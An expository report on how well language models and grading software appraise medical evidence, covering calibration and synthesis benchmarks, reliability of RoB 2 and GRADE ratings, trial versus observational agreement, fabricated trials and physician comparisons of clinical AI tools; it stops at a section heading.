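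These results give little support to the hope that models hold information about how strong the evidence is but leave it out of their answers. But the results don't rule out that models can appraise studies. Over 96% of the graded claims were single findings from the trial database, and their grades came from an automatic risk-of-bias score. The models received only a short statement of each finding. If a human expert read only that a drug reduced pain, and nothing about how the trial was done, they couldn't grade the finding either.

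The tested models were also small or old by current standards, with at most 70 billion parameters. They did not include closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, because outsiders can't read those models' internal states.

### Changing a prediction by the right amount

Weighing evidence also means changing one's mind by the right amount when a new result arrives. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested this on much newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in laboratory biology and genetics rather than clinical studies.

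In each test, the model is given a hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. It is then given up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The answer comes from a further experiment that the model is not shown. The other two types of test concern genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits.

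Both models ranked the hypotheses better than chance. Their AUROC was 0.752 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.737 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 0.5 is chance. But their probabilities were poor. The researchers measured these with the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *r*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *r* is 1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better. Half of the hypotheses were true, so always answering 50% would score 0.25. Neither model did significantly better than that.

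A model can rank hypotheses well and still get a poor Brier score. If it gives 30% to a true hypothesis and 10% to a false one, the ranking is perfect, but the Brier score is (0.49 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.25, the same as for always answering 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made this kind of error because their probabilities were generally too low.

This underconfidence may be partly an effect of the test. The researchers chose the hypotheses so that half would be true, but a biologist who didn't know that might reasonably expect most drugs to have no effect on most genes. When the researchers told the models to start from 50%, the probabilities improved modestly but the rankings got worse.

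The size of each change is more revealing, because the researchers measured it in a way that doesn't depend on where the model started. All the models overreacted to new results. The worst was Qwen3-30B, an open model, when it answered without reasoning first. Its changes in log odds were about eight times too large. A model that overreacts this much would move from 50% to 80% after a result that should have moved it only to about 55%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also overreacted, but less.

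The models also misjudged which results were relevant. In the drug experiments, every model gave too little weight to results from a different drug that works in the same way. Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries than to specific measurements that experts considered more relevant. In GRADE, this would be an error in judging indirectness.

Training helped considerably. Igoe and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-30B on 96,000 examples, rewarding accurate probabilities. The best version, Ibis0, had a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820, so a fairly small model did better than two of the leading ones. Another version came close to making changes of the right size.

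The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects. When the researchers trained the model on two kinds of experiment and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed at about the right level, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. A developer could perhaps train a model the same way on clinical trials, but would need thousands of questions with reliable answers. The researchers also presented each experiment as a short, standardized record with an effect and a measure of significance. None of the records required the model to notice that patients had dropped out or that investigators had switched the main outcome.

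### Current models that do their own searching

Two benchmarks from 2026 are closer to what a clinician would use, because the model searches for evidence and then writes a conclusion. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions from 268 recent Cochrane reviews while a filter hid the reviews. The models were told to give more weight to higher-quality evidence and to describe its limitations, but not how to grade it. Supporters of unaided judgement have a similar design in mind.

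The researchers broke each conclusion into single facts and used a language model to compare them with the Cochrane review. They graded the conclusions by F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missing facts. Among the eight systems in the main test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored highest, at 0.337. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 by the same method.

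The models are improving but still fall far short of the reviews. Searching did little to help some of them. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 0.332 from memory and 0.300 when it could search with the reviews hidden.

Jung and colleagues read the records of 20 attempts to see what had gone wrong. Eighteen contained errors in combining the evidence, such as presenting "very uncertain" evidence as more certain, or giving an effect size that appeared in none of the sources. Six contained errors in finding or choosing sources. The sample is small, but it suggests that better searching alone would not solve most of the problem.

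The test is harsh in some ways. It had no human comparison, so nobody knows how a second team of experts would score without seeing the review. The filter blocked web pages that contained the word "Cochrane", including legitimate medical papers, which often cite Cochrane reviews. A smaller model summarized each web page before the main model read it, and could easily have left out details about a study's methods.

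Jung and colleagues also compared general models with OpenEvidence, a product built for clinicians, this time without hiding the reviews. OpenEvidence scored 0.522, barely ahead of o3-deep-research, an already old general-purpose research agent, which scored 0.508. This is some support for the claim that specialized systems add little. But half of OpenEvidence's answers contained at least one fact that contradicted or overstated the review, so matching OpenEvidence is not a high standard.

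*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) took its 65 questions from even newer material, Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four open models searched PubMed and Europe PMC, another database of medical papers, and read the abstracts. They had to state the result, its certainty under GRADE and the harms. In the first part of the test, they were free to find the Cochrane review each question came from.

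When the model had read the review, 2.3% of answers failed, compared with 29.8% when it had never found the review. The models that read the review probably had easier questions, but the gap was still large when Gumus compared answers to the same question.

The models named a level of certainty within one step of the reviewers' rating in at least 96% of attempts. They were worse at choosing words to match it. Under GRADE's conventions, a treatment with high-certainty evidence "reduces" deaths, one with moderate certainty "probably reduces" them, and one with low certainty "may reduce" them. Depending on the model, 19% to 33% of attempts broke this rule, and 78% of those were worded too strongly. The wording was wrong most often for low-certainty evidence, in 48% of attempts. Even when given the review, models overstated the finding in 18% of answers.

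A typical error was to label the evidence "low certainty" and then write that a treatment "makes little or no difference". A busy clinician may read only the second statement. Such plain statements of no difference make up nearly half of the strongly worded answers, and Gumus leaves it to physicians to decide whether they should count as overstatements.

In the second part, Gumus hid the reviews and limited the search to papers that were available when the reviewers searched. Average scores fell from 0.84–0.90 to 0.32–0.57. This time the models were more often too cautious. Of 17 failed answers that Gumus had examined in detail, ten gave a lower certainty than the reviewers and two claimed too much. Low certainty may have been appropriate for the few abstracts the models had found.

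Models are therefore not always overconfident. The models in MedEvidence avoided the answer "uncertain", Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol started too low but overreacted to each result, and the models in this test were cautious when they lacked a review. In each case, the models' responses were poorly matched to the strength of the evidence. A general instruction to be more cautious would correct some answers but make others worse.

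The models' answers also varied between attempts. Gumus ran every question in the first part three times, and all three answers passed for 71% to 89% of the questions, depending on the model. Two clinicians who asked the same question could therefore receive answers of quite different quality. A fixed rule at least gives the same paper the same score each time.

Language models graded all these answers, using criteria that Gumus drafted. Physicians are now reviewing the criteria, but none has yet graded an answer. The test included no closed models.

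### What a fair test would need

No test so far has given a leading current model everything that human reviewers use.

| Test | Most recent models | What the models could read |
|---|---|---|
| Polzak and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and others from early 2025, since superseded | Abstracts, with full text for about a third of the studies |
| Wang and Chen | GPT-5, since superseded | The question alone, or with up to three abstracts |
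| Tayebi Arasteh | Open models of up to 70 billion parameters, mostly superseded | A short claim |
| Igoe and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026 | Short records of biological experiments |
| Jung and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol, from 2026 | Search results, passages from free papers and summaries of web pages |
| Gumus | Four open models, tested in October 2026 | Abstracts |

The evidence against unaided judgement is strongest for models from 2025 working with abstracts. The best evidence on the newest models is that they still produce incomplete or overstated conclusions when they have to find the studies themselves. The earlier test of conflicting abstracts, which included GPT-6.1 Terra, is also evidence against unaided judgement. None of this shows how well a current model would appraise a trial from the full report.

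That gap matters because an agent can already open a full paper, look up the trial's registration and compare the planned main outcome with the published one. Paywalls and short appointments would limit such an agent, as they limit automated synthesis.

A fair test would take questions from new systematic reviews and give a current model the full text and registry entry for every included study. The model would produce one set of answers using only its own judgement, and another with the reviewers' risk-of-bias ratings but not their conclusions. If both sets matched the reviews equally well, fixed grades would be adding little. If the ratings made the answers clearly better, developers would have good reason to supply them. The test should also include questions on which sound and flawed studies point to different answers, because a model can do well on other questions without weighing the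 evidence.

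## How far grades of evidence can be trusted

Every way of sorting evidence depends on a person or a program judging how reliable each study is. Those judgements help only if different raters would give the same study similar grades and if studies with better grades are in fact closer to the truth. Raters can agree even when their grades are based on something unrelated to a study's accuracy.

### How often trained reviewers agree

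Cochrane's current tool for judging randomized trials, RoB 2, dates from 2019. As *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* explains, reviewers apply it to one outcome at a time and consider five possible sources of bias, called domains: the randomization process, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. For each domain, they answer several "signaling questions" about what the investigators did, and an algorithm uses the answers to suggest a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall rating is generally the same as the worst domain's rating.

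In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently apply the tool to one outcome from each of 70 trials. The raters' agreement on the overall rating had a kappa of 0.16, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than expected by chance.

Kappa is easiest to understand with two raters. In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) compared Cochrane reviewers' overall ratings of 75 trials with ChatGPT-4o's, using the older version of the tool.

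| | ChatGPT: low | ChatGPT: unclear | ChatGPT: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cochrane: low** | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| **Cochrane: unclear** | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| **Cochrane: high** | 12 | 13 | 28 | 53 |
| **Total** | 24 | 21 | 30 | 75 |

The two agreed on 7 + 3 + 28 = 38 trials, or 50.7%. If each had handed out the same number of each rating at random, they would still have agreed on some. That chance agreement comes from multiplying the matching totals:

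(12 × 24 + 10 × 21 + 53 × 30) / 75² = 37.1%

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could have been:

(0.507 − 0.371) / (1 − 0.371) = 0.22

Correcting for chance matters here because a program that rated every trial "high" would have matched the reviewers on 53 of the 75 trials (70.7%), well above ChatGPT's score, but its kappa would be 0. Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all the studies belong in one category, even if the raters seldom disagree. By convention, researchers call kappa values up to 0.20 "slight", from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", and from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate".

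In a 2020 study, Minozzi and colleagues measured agreement among four experienced raters, using a version of kappa for more than two people, and found that they agreed only slightly. Agreement was highest, at 0.45, on the randomization process, which trial reports usually describe in a sentence or two that a reader can check. It was lowest, at 0.04, on departures from the intended treatment when the raters were judging the effect of being assigned to a treatment. Agreement on the remaining domains was between 0.22 and 0.30. Because the worst domain usually sets the overall rating, a disagreement about one domain can change it.

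Raters agree more after practice and instructions specific to the topic, but these take time. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) followed four raters working on a Cochrane review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. On the first five trials, their overall agreement was −0.15, worse than chance. The team then wrote instructions for answering the tool's signaling questions for this disease and treatment, which took about 40 hours including the practice round. Agreement rose to 0.11 on those five trials and 0.42 on the other 11, while the time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. A program that rates trials in every field of medicine has no such instructions for most fields.

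Separate teams can differ even more. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared the published ratings of 109 physical therapy trials with ratings by outside reviewers who had not seen the published ones. Using the older tool, the two groups had an overall kappa of only 0.02, but they agreed well on how the investigators had generated the random sequence (0.62). For RoB 2, *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* cites research in which kappa ranged from 0.19 to 0.63 across Cochrane reviews. The lowest of these values is slightly above the 0.16 of the 2020 study.

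Some published ratings also come from misuse of the tool. In *Adherence of systematic reviews to Cochrane RoB2 guidance was frequently poor*, Minozzi, Gonzalez-Lorenzo and colleagues (2022) examined 59 reviews with several primary outcomes and found that only 17 had produced more than one set of ratings. The others gave each trial a single rating, even though a trial's results can be reliable for deaths, which are hard to miscount, and unreliable for pain. Software that copies such a rating may attach it to the wrong outcome.

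GRADE ratings, which cover a whole body of evidence, look more consistent. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked ten students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group to rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. On a reliability scale that also runs up to 1, pairs of students scored 0.31 by impression and 0.66 with GRADE. Pairs of working group members scored 0.27 and 0.72, so without GRADE the experts were no more consistent than the students.

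The raters had just completed two training exercises, and GRADE's developers were among the authors. *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews* reports a less favorable result. Two reviewers graded 51 outcomes from one review, and their kappa for the final rating was 0.44. Kappa was 0.84 for consistency between studies, which reviewers can largely read off a statistic, but 0.18 for precision, which requires them to decide how large a benefit would matter to a patient. One reviewer accepted all the evidence as direct, while the other accepted only some.

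### How well software matches the reviewers

ChatGPT-4o's kappa of 0.22 is slightly higher than the four human raters' 0.16, but ChatGPT used the older tool and read only the methods section of each trial. Its mistakes matter more than its average agreement because a search system using its ratings would have moved some poor trials up the list. ChatGPT rated 12 of the 53 trials that Cochrane reviewers rated high-risk as low-risk. When Rose and colleagues ran the same prompt again, ChatGPT gave the same overall rating for 74.7% of trials.

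Access to the full report does not solve the problem. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from early 2025 on the full text of 200 trials, with the protocol where one was available. The models' agreement with published human ratings, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 with the older tool and from 0.06 to 0.13 with RoB 2. On RoB 2, most of the models rated nearly every trial "some concerns" and identified at most 55% of the trials that reviewers had rated high-risk. Even when prompted, the models failed to find protocols that were publicly available. Supplying the reviewers' ratings for selective reporting in those cases did not improve overall agreement, so the missing protocols were not the main cause of the low agreement.

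URSE is a program that produces GRADE ratings. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (Oliveira dos Santos, Belo and colleagues, 2025) compared its ratings for 115 Cochrane reviews with those of human evaluators. The ratings matched in 63.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.44. The two human reviewers in the less favorable GRADE test had the same kappa, though the two studies covered different evidence.

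URSE gets this far by replacing judgements with quantities that a program can calculate. It rates imprecision by the number of participants, with 97% accuracy, and inconsistency by I², the percentage of the variation between results that exceeds chance, with 90% accuracy. It was only 73% accurate on risk of bias, where a program has to interpret what investigators wrote. Counting participants also only approximates imprecision as GRADE defines it, because two bodies of evidence with 3,000 patients each can differ greatly in precision if 300 people died in one and six in the other. Oliveira dos Santos and colleagues advise against fully automating the rating and suggest using URSE alongside human evaluators.

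*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that tested whether a model's ratings follow from its own answers. In the RoB 2 part, ten models answered 22 signaling questions for each of 626 trial results, then rated each domain and the result as a whole. A program then applied Cochrane's rules to the same answers to determine the ratings they implied.

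The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost always recognized which questions applied, and its overall rating matched the worst of its domain ratings 99.6% of the time. It was weaker at turning its answers into domain ratings, which matched the ratings those answers implied in 87.6% of cases. Errors across the five domains added up, so its reasoning was consistent from start to finish for only 45.1% of results. Several open models were consistent for almost none.

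These mismatches may make the models look worse at appraisal than they are. Cochrane's algorithm only proposes a rating, and a human reviewer may override it for a good reason, so some of the mismatches could be defensible. The researchers measured accuracy separately from consistency, by comparing domain ratings with those of experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts 67.9% of the time when it chose the rating itself, and 70.8% when the program derived the rating from its answers. Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model, went from 46.4% to 66.5%, while GPT 5.1 gained almost nothing. A developer can have a model answer the factual questions and use ordinary code to apply the rules, which takes little effort and also shows a reader where a rating came from.

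In another part of the benchmark, models had to quote the sentences that justified a rating. Up to 48% of all answers gave the right rating without closely matching the experts' quotation. Huang and colleagues call these "blind guesses", but the term is too strong, because the test demanded a near-identical quotation and a model could have relied on a different sentence that was just as good. With the loosest matching threshold, Gemini 3 Flash's share of such guesses dropped from over 46% to 3%. More worryingly, models gave the wrong rating 19% to 40% of the time even when they quoted the right passage.

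Kurate (Vowels and Cummins, October 2026) collects each trial's registry entry, protocol and any retraction notice, and compares them with the published report. It then scores the paper on eight dimensions, such as statistical power and selective reporting, grades it from A to F and classifies it as fit or unfit for use as evidence. Each judgement links to the passage it is based on.

Kurate extracts facts well. On documents that were not used to develop it, it matched expert labels for 221 of 242 items in trial protocols and 294 of 370 in published results. It did worse on numbers, finding the right confidence interval in 19 of 30 cases. Nobody has tested its grades, or its decisions about which papers to exclude, in a comparable way, because no set of expert judgements exists to compare them with. The grades and decisions also sometimes conflict. Kurate gave 280 papers an A but excluded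 72 of them as unfit to use.

Its grades also depend on how much documentation is available for a trial. Only 4.3% of papers from before 2000 received a C or better, compared with 71.0% of those from 2020 onwards. Trials may well have improved, but few investigators in the 1980s could have registered a trial in advance, so a low score for an old trial may reflect missing documents more than bad methods.

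### What accuracy means when experts disagree

All these tests treat one set of human ratings as correct, so a model's measured accuracy depends on which set is used. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the same model ratings matched Cochrane's overall judgements 57.5% of the time and those of the study's own reviewers 65% of the time. For selective reporting, the figures were 73.8% and 93.8%.

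A simple case shows where the ceiling lies. Suppose every trial really is either high-risk or low-risk, and each of two teams is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

A program as good as either team would also match one team's grades 68% of the time, while a perfect program would match them only 80% of the time. A program that had learned that team's habits, including its errors, could score higher than the perfect one. So URSE's 63.2% might be close to what a second group of reviewers would achieve, or well short of it, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

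A better test would have several people rate the same studies independently, then compare how well the program agrees with each of them with how well they agree with one another. That would show whether the program could replace one rater without a noticeable difference in the ratings. It wouldn't show that the raters were right, since a whole profession can share a mistaken idea of what makes a trial reliable. To check that, researchers have to compare grades with results.

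### Whether better grades mean truer results

We don't know the true effects of treatments, so grades can only be checked indirectly. If risk-of-bias ratings identify real flaws, trials with bad ratings should report larger benefits than trials with good ratings. *Evaluation of the Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing the risk of bias* cites research in which trials at high risk of bias did give more exaggerated effects than those at low risk. The ratings therefore carry some information despite the low kappas. Random rating errors would tend to shrink the measured difference between the two groups, so the true difference may be larger.

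The more familiar test compares study types. If randomized trials are rightly ranked above observational studies, the two should give different answers at least some of the time. In the Cochrane review *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*, Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024) gathered 47 earlier reviews that had compared the two, and used data from 34 of them in the main analysis. They divided the effect in trials by the effect in observational studies to get a "ratio of ratios". For example, if trials found a risk ratio of 0.81 for death and observational studies found 0.75, the ratio of ratios would be 0.81 / 0.75 = 1.08.

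The average was 1.08, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 1.15, so the two kinds of study differ little or not at all on average. For drugs alone, the average was 1.12. Toews and colleagues rated the certainty of their finding as low, partly because the reviews disagreed with one another much more than chance would explain.

A clinician needs to know about that disagreement, which an average can hide. If observational studies doubled a drug's apparent effect for one question and halved it for the next, the average ratio would be 1 and both answers would be badly wrong. *Evaluating agreement between bodies of evidence* measured the spread over 120 comparisons between trials and cohort studies. The average ratio was 1.04, but the 95% prediction interval for a new question ran from 0.63 to 1.71. Suppose cohort studies of a drug find a risk ratio for death of 0.80. Trials of the same drug could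 then plausibly find a risk ratio anywhere from 0.50 to 1.37, which means anything from half as many deaths to over a third more. In nutrition research, *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* found an average of 1.00 and a similar spread, from 0.64 to 1.56.

Drug studies show the same pattern. Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, compared the two kinds of study within 346 meta-analyses and found no consistent difference on average. Yet in 37.6% of the meta-analyses, the two kinds led to different statistical conclusions. Much of that could be chance, since a small group of studies often misses an effect that a larger one detects. In 15.6% of the meta-analyses, the disagreement was larger than chance would explain. *Comparative effectiveness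 and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* reports a higher figure, an "extreme difference" in about 43% of 74 comparisons, but it counted differences without allowing for chance.

Hormone therapy after menopause is the best-known case. Large observational studies linked it to less heart disease, but in 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomized trial of more than 16,000 women, found slightly more heart disease among those who took it. Later analyses traced much of the difference to when women started treatment. Many women in the observational studies had started soon after menopause, while those in the trial were on average in their sixties, so the two kinds of study were partly about different questions. When trials and observational studies disagree, it doesn't always mean that the observational studies were biased, and Toews and colleagues advise researchers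 to consider whether the studies addressed different questions.

The case for ranking trials first is weaker for harms. Golder, Loke and Bland (2011), in *Meta-analyses of Adverse Effects Data Derived from Randomised Controlled Trials*, found no difference on average between the risks reported by trials and by observational studies. An average can hide differences in individual comparisons. But trials are often too small to detect a rare harm, so if a search ranks observational studies low, clinicians may miss the only useful evidence.

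### Objections to ranking evidence by study type

Philosophers of science have attacked evidence hierarchies on more basic grounds. In *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002), John Worrall argued that random assignment makes two groups alike only on average, over endless repetitions, whereas investigators run a trial once. Countless things could affect whether a patient recovers, so in any actual trial some of them will almost certainly be unbalanced between the groups.

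The statistician Stephen Senn has replied that a valid analysis doesn't need every factor to balance. Only the factors' combined effect on the outcome matters, and the confidence interval already allows for the chance that this effect favors one group. His reply works for a large, well-run trial, but it doesn't show that a small, careless trial is better than a careful cohort study. Worrall's wider point was that the advantage of randomizing is a matter of degree.

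One of Worrall's examples is ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs for newborns who can't breathe. Roughly four in five of these babies had died on earlier treatments, and roughly four in five survived on the machine. Worrall thought this convincing without any trial. GRADE lets reviewers raise the rating when an effect is very large. The risk ratio for death here, 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, would normally raise the evidence one level, from low to moderate, which is still lower than Worrall thought it deserved.

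Nancy Cartwright argues in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007) that even a perfect trial shows only that a treatment worked in the people who took part. Whether it will work in others depends on conditions that the trial may never have identified. The history of spironolactone fits her argument. A 1999 trial found that the drug saved lives in severe heart failure. Doctors in Ontario then prescribed it widely, often to patients who were older, had weaker kidneys and were monitored less closely than those in the trial, and hospital admissions for dangerously high potassium rose sharply.

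Reviewers using GRADE can address this objection by lowering the rating for indirectness. They still assume that a result carries over unless they see a reason to doubt it, whereas Cartwright wants positive evidence that the necessary conditions are present. GRADE's assumption saves a lot of work and is usually harmless for a typical drug in a typical patient, but Cartwright's demand is more sensible when the patient is frail and takes six other drugs.

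In *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014), Jacob Stegenga proposed abandoning evidence hierarchies altogether. He argued that studies differ in many ways at once, and that any scheme for combining these differences into a single rank needs weights that nobody can justify. As a result, he argued, raters will rank the same studies differently, even when they use the same scheme. The kappas for RoB 2 are strong evidence that raters do disagree in this way.

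But the alternative to a flawed scheme is unaided judgement, which was far less consistent in the test by Mustafa and colleagues. GRADE's defenders also point out that it isn't a strict hierarchy. Study type only sets the starting level, and reviewers can start observational evidence at high if they use ROBINS-I, a newer tool that compares each study with an ideal trial, though they then usually lower it for confounding. In their Cochrane handbook chapter, *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects*, Reeves, Deeks and colleagues (2024) likewise tell reviewers to put less emphasis on labels such as "cohort" and to look at specific features, such as which parts of a study its investigators planned in advance. Some defenders even welcome the judgement involved. Gionfriddo (2016), for example, titled a comment on an earlier rating algorithm *Subjectivity is a strength*.

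These replies defend GRADE better than they defend software that grades evidence. A program that awards points for the publication type in PubMed's record uses the kind of label that Reeves and colleagues warn against, and it lacks the later steps in which a reviewer could correct the starting level.

### Fabricated trials

Critics and defenders mostly assume that the investigators did what they reported. In 2021, John Carlisle, an anesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, published a check of 526 trials submitted to it over three years. When he had only the manuscript, he found false data in 6 of 373 trials, or 2%. When he also had the spreadsheet with each patient's results, he found false data in 67 of 153, or 44%. The journal had requested some spreadsheets because editors were suspicious, and later requested them from all authors in certain countries, so 44% is not the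 rate among trials in general. But anyone who rates a published paper lacks the spreadsheet, as Carlisle did when he found false data in only 2% of trials.

A risk-of-bias tool offers little protection against fabricated trials. Reviewers use it to judge whether the reported methods were sound, and someone who fabricates a trial can describe sound methods.

In November 2020, Egyptian researchers led by Ahmed Elgazzar posted a preprint of a randomized trial in which ivermectin, a cheap drug for parasites, appeared to prevent most deaths from COVID-19. Two meta-analyses published in mid-2021 included the trial. Bryant and colleagues pooled 15 trials, found 62% fewer deaths (risk ratio 0.38), and rated the evidence as moderate certainty under GRADE. Hill and colleagues reported 56% fewer deaths.

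In July 2021, Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, reported that the preprint contained copied text and that its data included patients who had died before the trial began. The server then withdrew the preprint. Other ivermectin trials also had serious problems. When Hill and colleagues repeated their analysis without the trials that were possibly fraudulent or at high risk of bias, the remaining difference in deaths was small enough to be due to chance. Large trials published in 2022 found no meaningful benefit. A clinician who looked for the highest-ranking kind of evidence in the summer of 2021 would have found a meta-analysis of randomized trials that favored a drug that didn't work.

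A Cochrane review published that same July by Popp and colleagues rated the evidence on deaths in hospital patients as very low certainty. Its strict criteria excluded the Egyptian trial because the comparison group had taken hydroxychloroquine, not because of fraud, so avoiding that trial was partly luck.

Fabricated data can even raise a grade. For the hypothetical pneumonia drug, reviewers rated the evidence from three trials as low certainty. That rating could rise if they included a fabricated trial D, with 12 deaths among 300 patients on the drug and 30 among 300 on placebo.

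| | Trials A to C | With trial D |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths per 1,000 | 24 | 31 |
| 95% interval | 44 to 3 | 49 to 13 |
| Lowered for risk of bias in trial A | One level | One level |
| Lowered for imprecision | One level | Probably not |
| Certainty | Low | Moderate |

Trial D doesn't look out of place, because chance could explain the differences between the four results. Including it narrows the interval enough that even the smallest plausible benefit seems worthwhile, so the reviewers no longer have a clear reason to mark the evidence down for imprecision. Any program that applied the same rules would make the same mistake.

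Some checks need only the published paper. The GRIM test, for example, relies on the fact that averages of whole numbers can take only certain values. If 20 patients each give a whole-number pain score from 0 to 10 and the paper reports a mean of 3.48, the scores would have to add up to 69.6, which is impossible. Software can run this test on thousands of papers, although it would miss careful fabrication and flag honest typing errors. Vowels and Cummins mention INSPECT-SR, a framework reviewers can use to assess whether a trial is trustworthy, and INSPECT-AI, a tool in which a language model assists them. Kurate does not yet run numerical checks like GRIM, but it looks up retractions and public comments on a paper, which would have helped with ivermectin only after July 2021.

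### What a grade can tell a clinician

A GRADE rating is most useful near either end of the scale. Raters seldom confuse a consistent set of large trials with three case reports, so a clinician can rely on the difference between high and very low certainty. The difference between low and moderate is much less reliable, because trained reviewers often disagree by one level. If URSE's rate of agreement holds elsewhere, its ratings would differ from human ratings more than a third of the time. The equivalent figure for commercial grades such as EvidenceGrade is not public.

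A grade cannot show that the data are genuine. Even a high grade does not settle what to do, because a recommendation also depends on the balance between good and bad consequences, as *GRADE guidelines 1* (2011) sets out. If strong evidence shows that a drug prevents only one stroke in 500 patients, that small benefit can be a good reason not to take it.

The reasons behind a grade are often more useful than the grade itself. A clinician who reads "low certainty, because doctors in the largest trial could foresee which treatment the next patient would get" can check that reason, disagree with it or weigh it against what they know of their own patient. A clinician given only a C has to trust the person or system that assigned it.

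## Whether clinicians get better answers from sorted evidence

Grading evidence could improve answers even though reviewers often disagree about the grades. To find out, researchers have to compare the answers or, better still, the decisions clinicians make after reading them. So far, they have mostly compared whole products.

### OpenEvidence against three general-purpose models

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (June 2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues had 149 practicing US physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The 620 questions were ones doctors had typed into OpenEvidence during a single week, lightly reworded to protect privacy. The general-purpose models could search the web.

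Each physician saw questions from their own specialty, with two answers side by side in the same layout and no product names. For each of five qualities, the physician chose the better answer or rated the two about equal. The main measure is the win difference:

(wins − losses) / comparisons

Physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and tied in the rest. OpenEvidence's win difference against GPT-5.5 is therefore 30.3 percentage points. A system's overall score is the average of its win differences against the other three systems.

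| | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence won on every quality. But the 24.7-point margin measures preference, not how many answers were correct, since one of two wrong answers can still win. When the researchers counted only ratings of "much better", the margin for accuracy shrank to 9.6 points.

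The largest margin was for source quality, which is odd because the physicians in this main analysis saw no citations. They had to judge the sources from the text alone, for instance from whether it named a guideline. In a second group that saw citations, the margin rose to 59.3 points. However, citations can reveal which product an answer came from, and about half of all the raters had OpenEvidence accounts. Across both groups, account holders gave OpenEvidence a margin of 33.8 points for accuracy, compared with 22.6 points from raters without accounts.

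Answer length mattered too. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which may partly explain why it came last. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead, because OpenEvidence was still 17.2 points ahead on accuracy when its answer was shorter.

Physicians who rated the same pair of answers often disagreed, so one physician's preference is a poor guide to another's. Their ratings were within one step of each other on the five-step scale about three quarters of the time, but that is a lenient test. Kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and only 0.09 for verifiability. Random disagreement tends to pull a win difference towards zero, so it can't have produced OpenEvidence's lead.

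OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed the surveys and paid the raters. It contacted 12,000 physicians, and the 1.2% who completed the evaluation may not be typical. But none of the authors is affiliated with the company, and Feng analyzed the ratings by a plan fixed in advance, without knowing which product was which. The paper names no funder. Two of its authors, Patel and Jena, also wrote the *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence's use. A coauthor of that study, Samuel Finlayson, was one of the company's contacts for this one.

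The choice of questions may have helped OpenEvidence, since doctors probably ask it the kinds of questions it handles well. On 187 questions from HealthBench, a public test set, its margin in accuracy was 14.1 points. Feng and colleagues have published the OpenEvidence questions with all the answers and ratings, so other researchers can check them.

### A study with the opposite result

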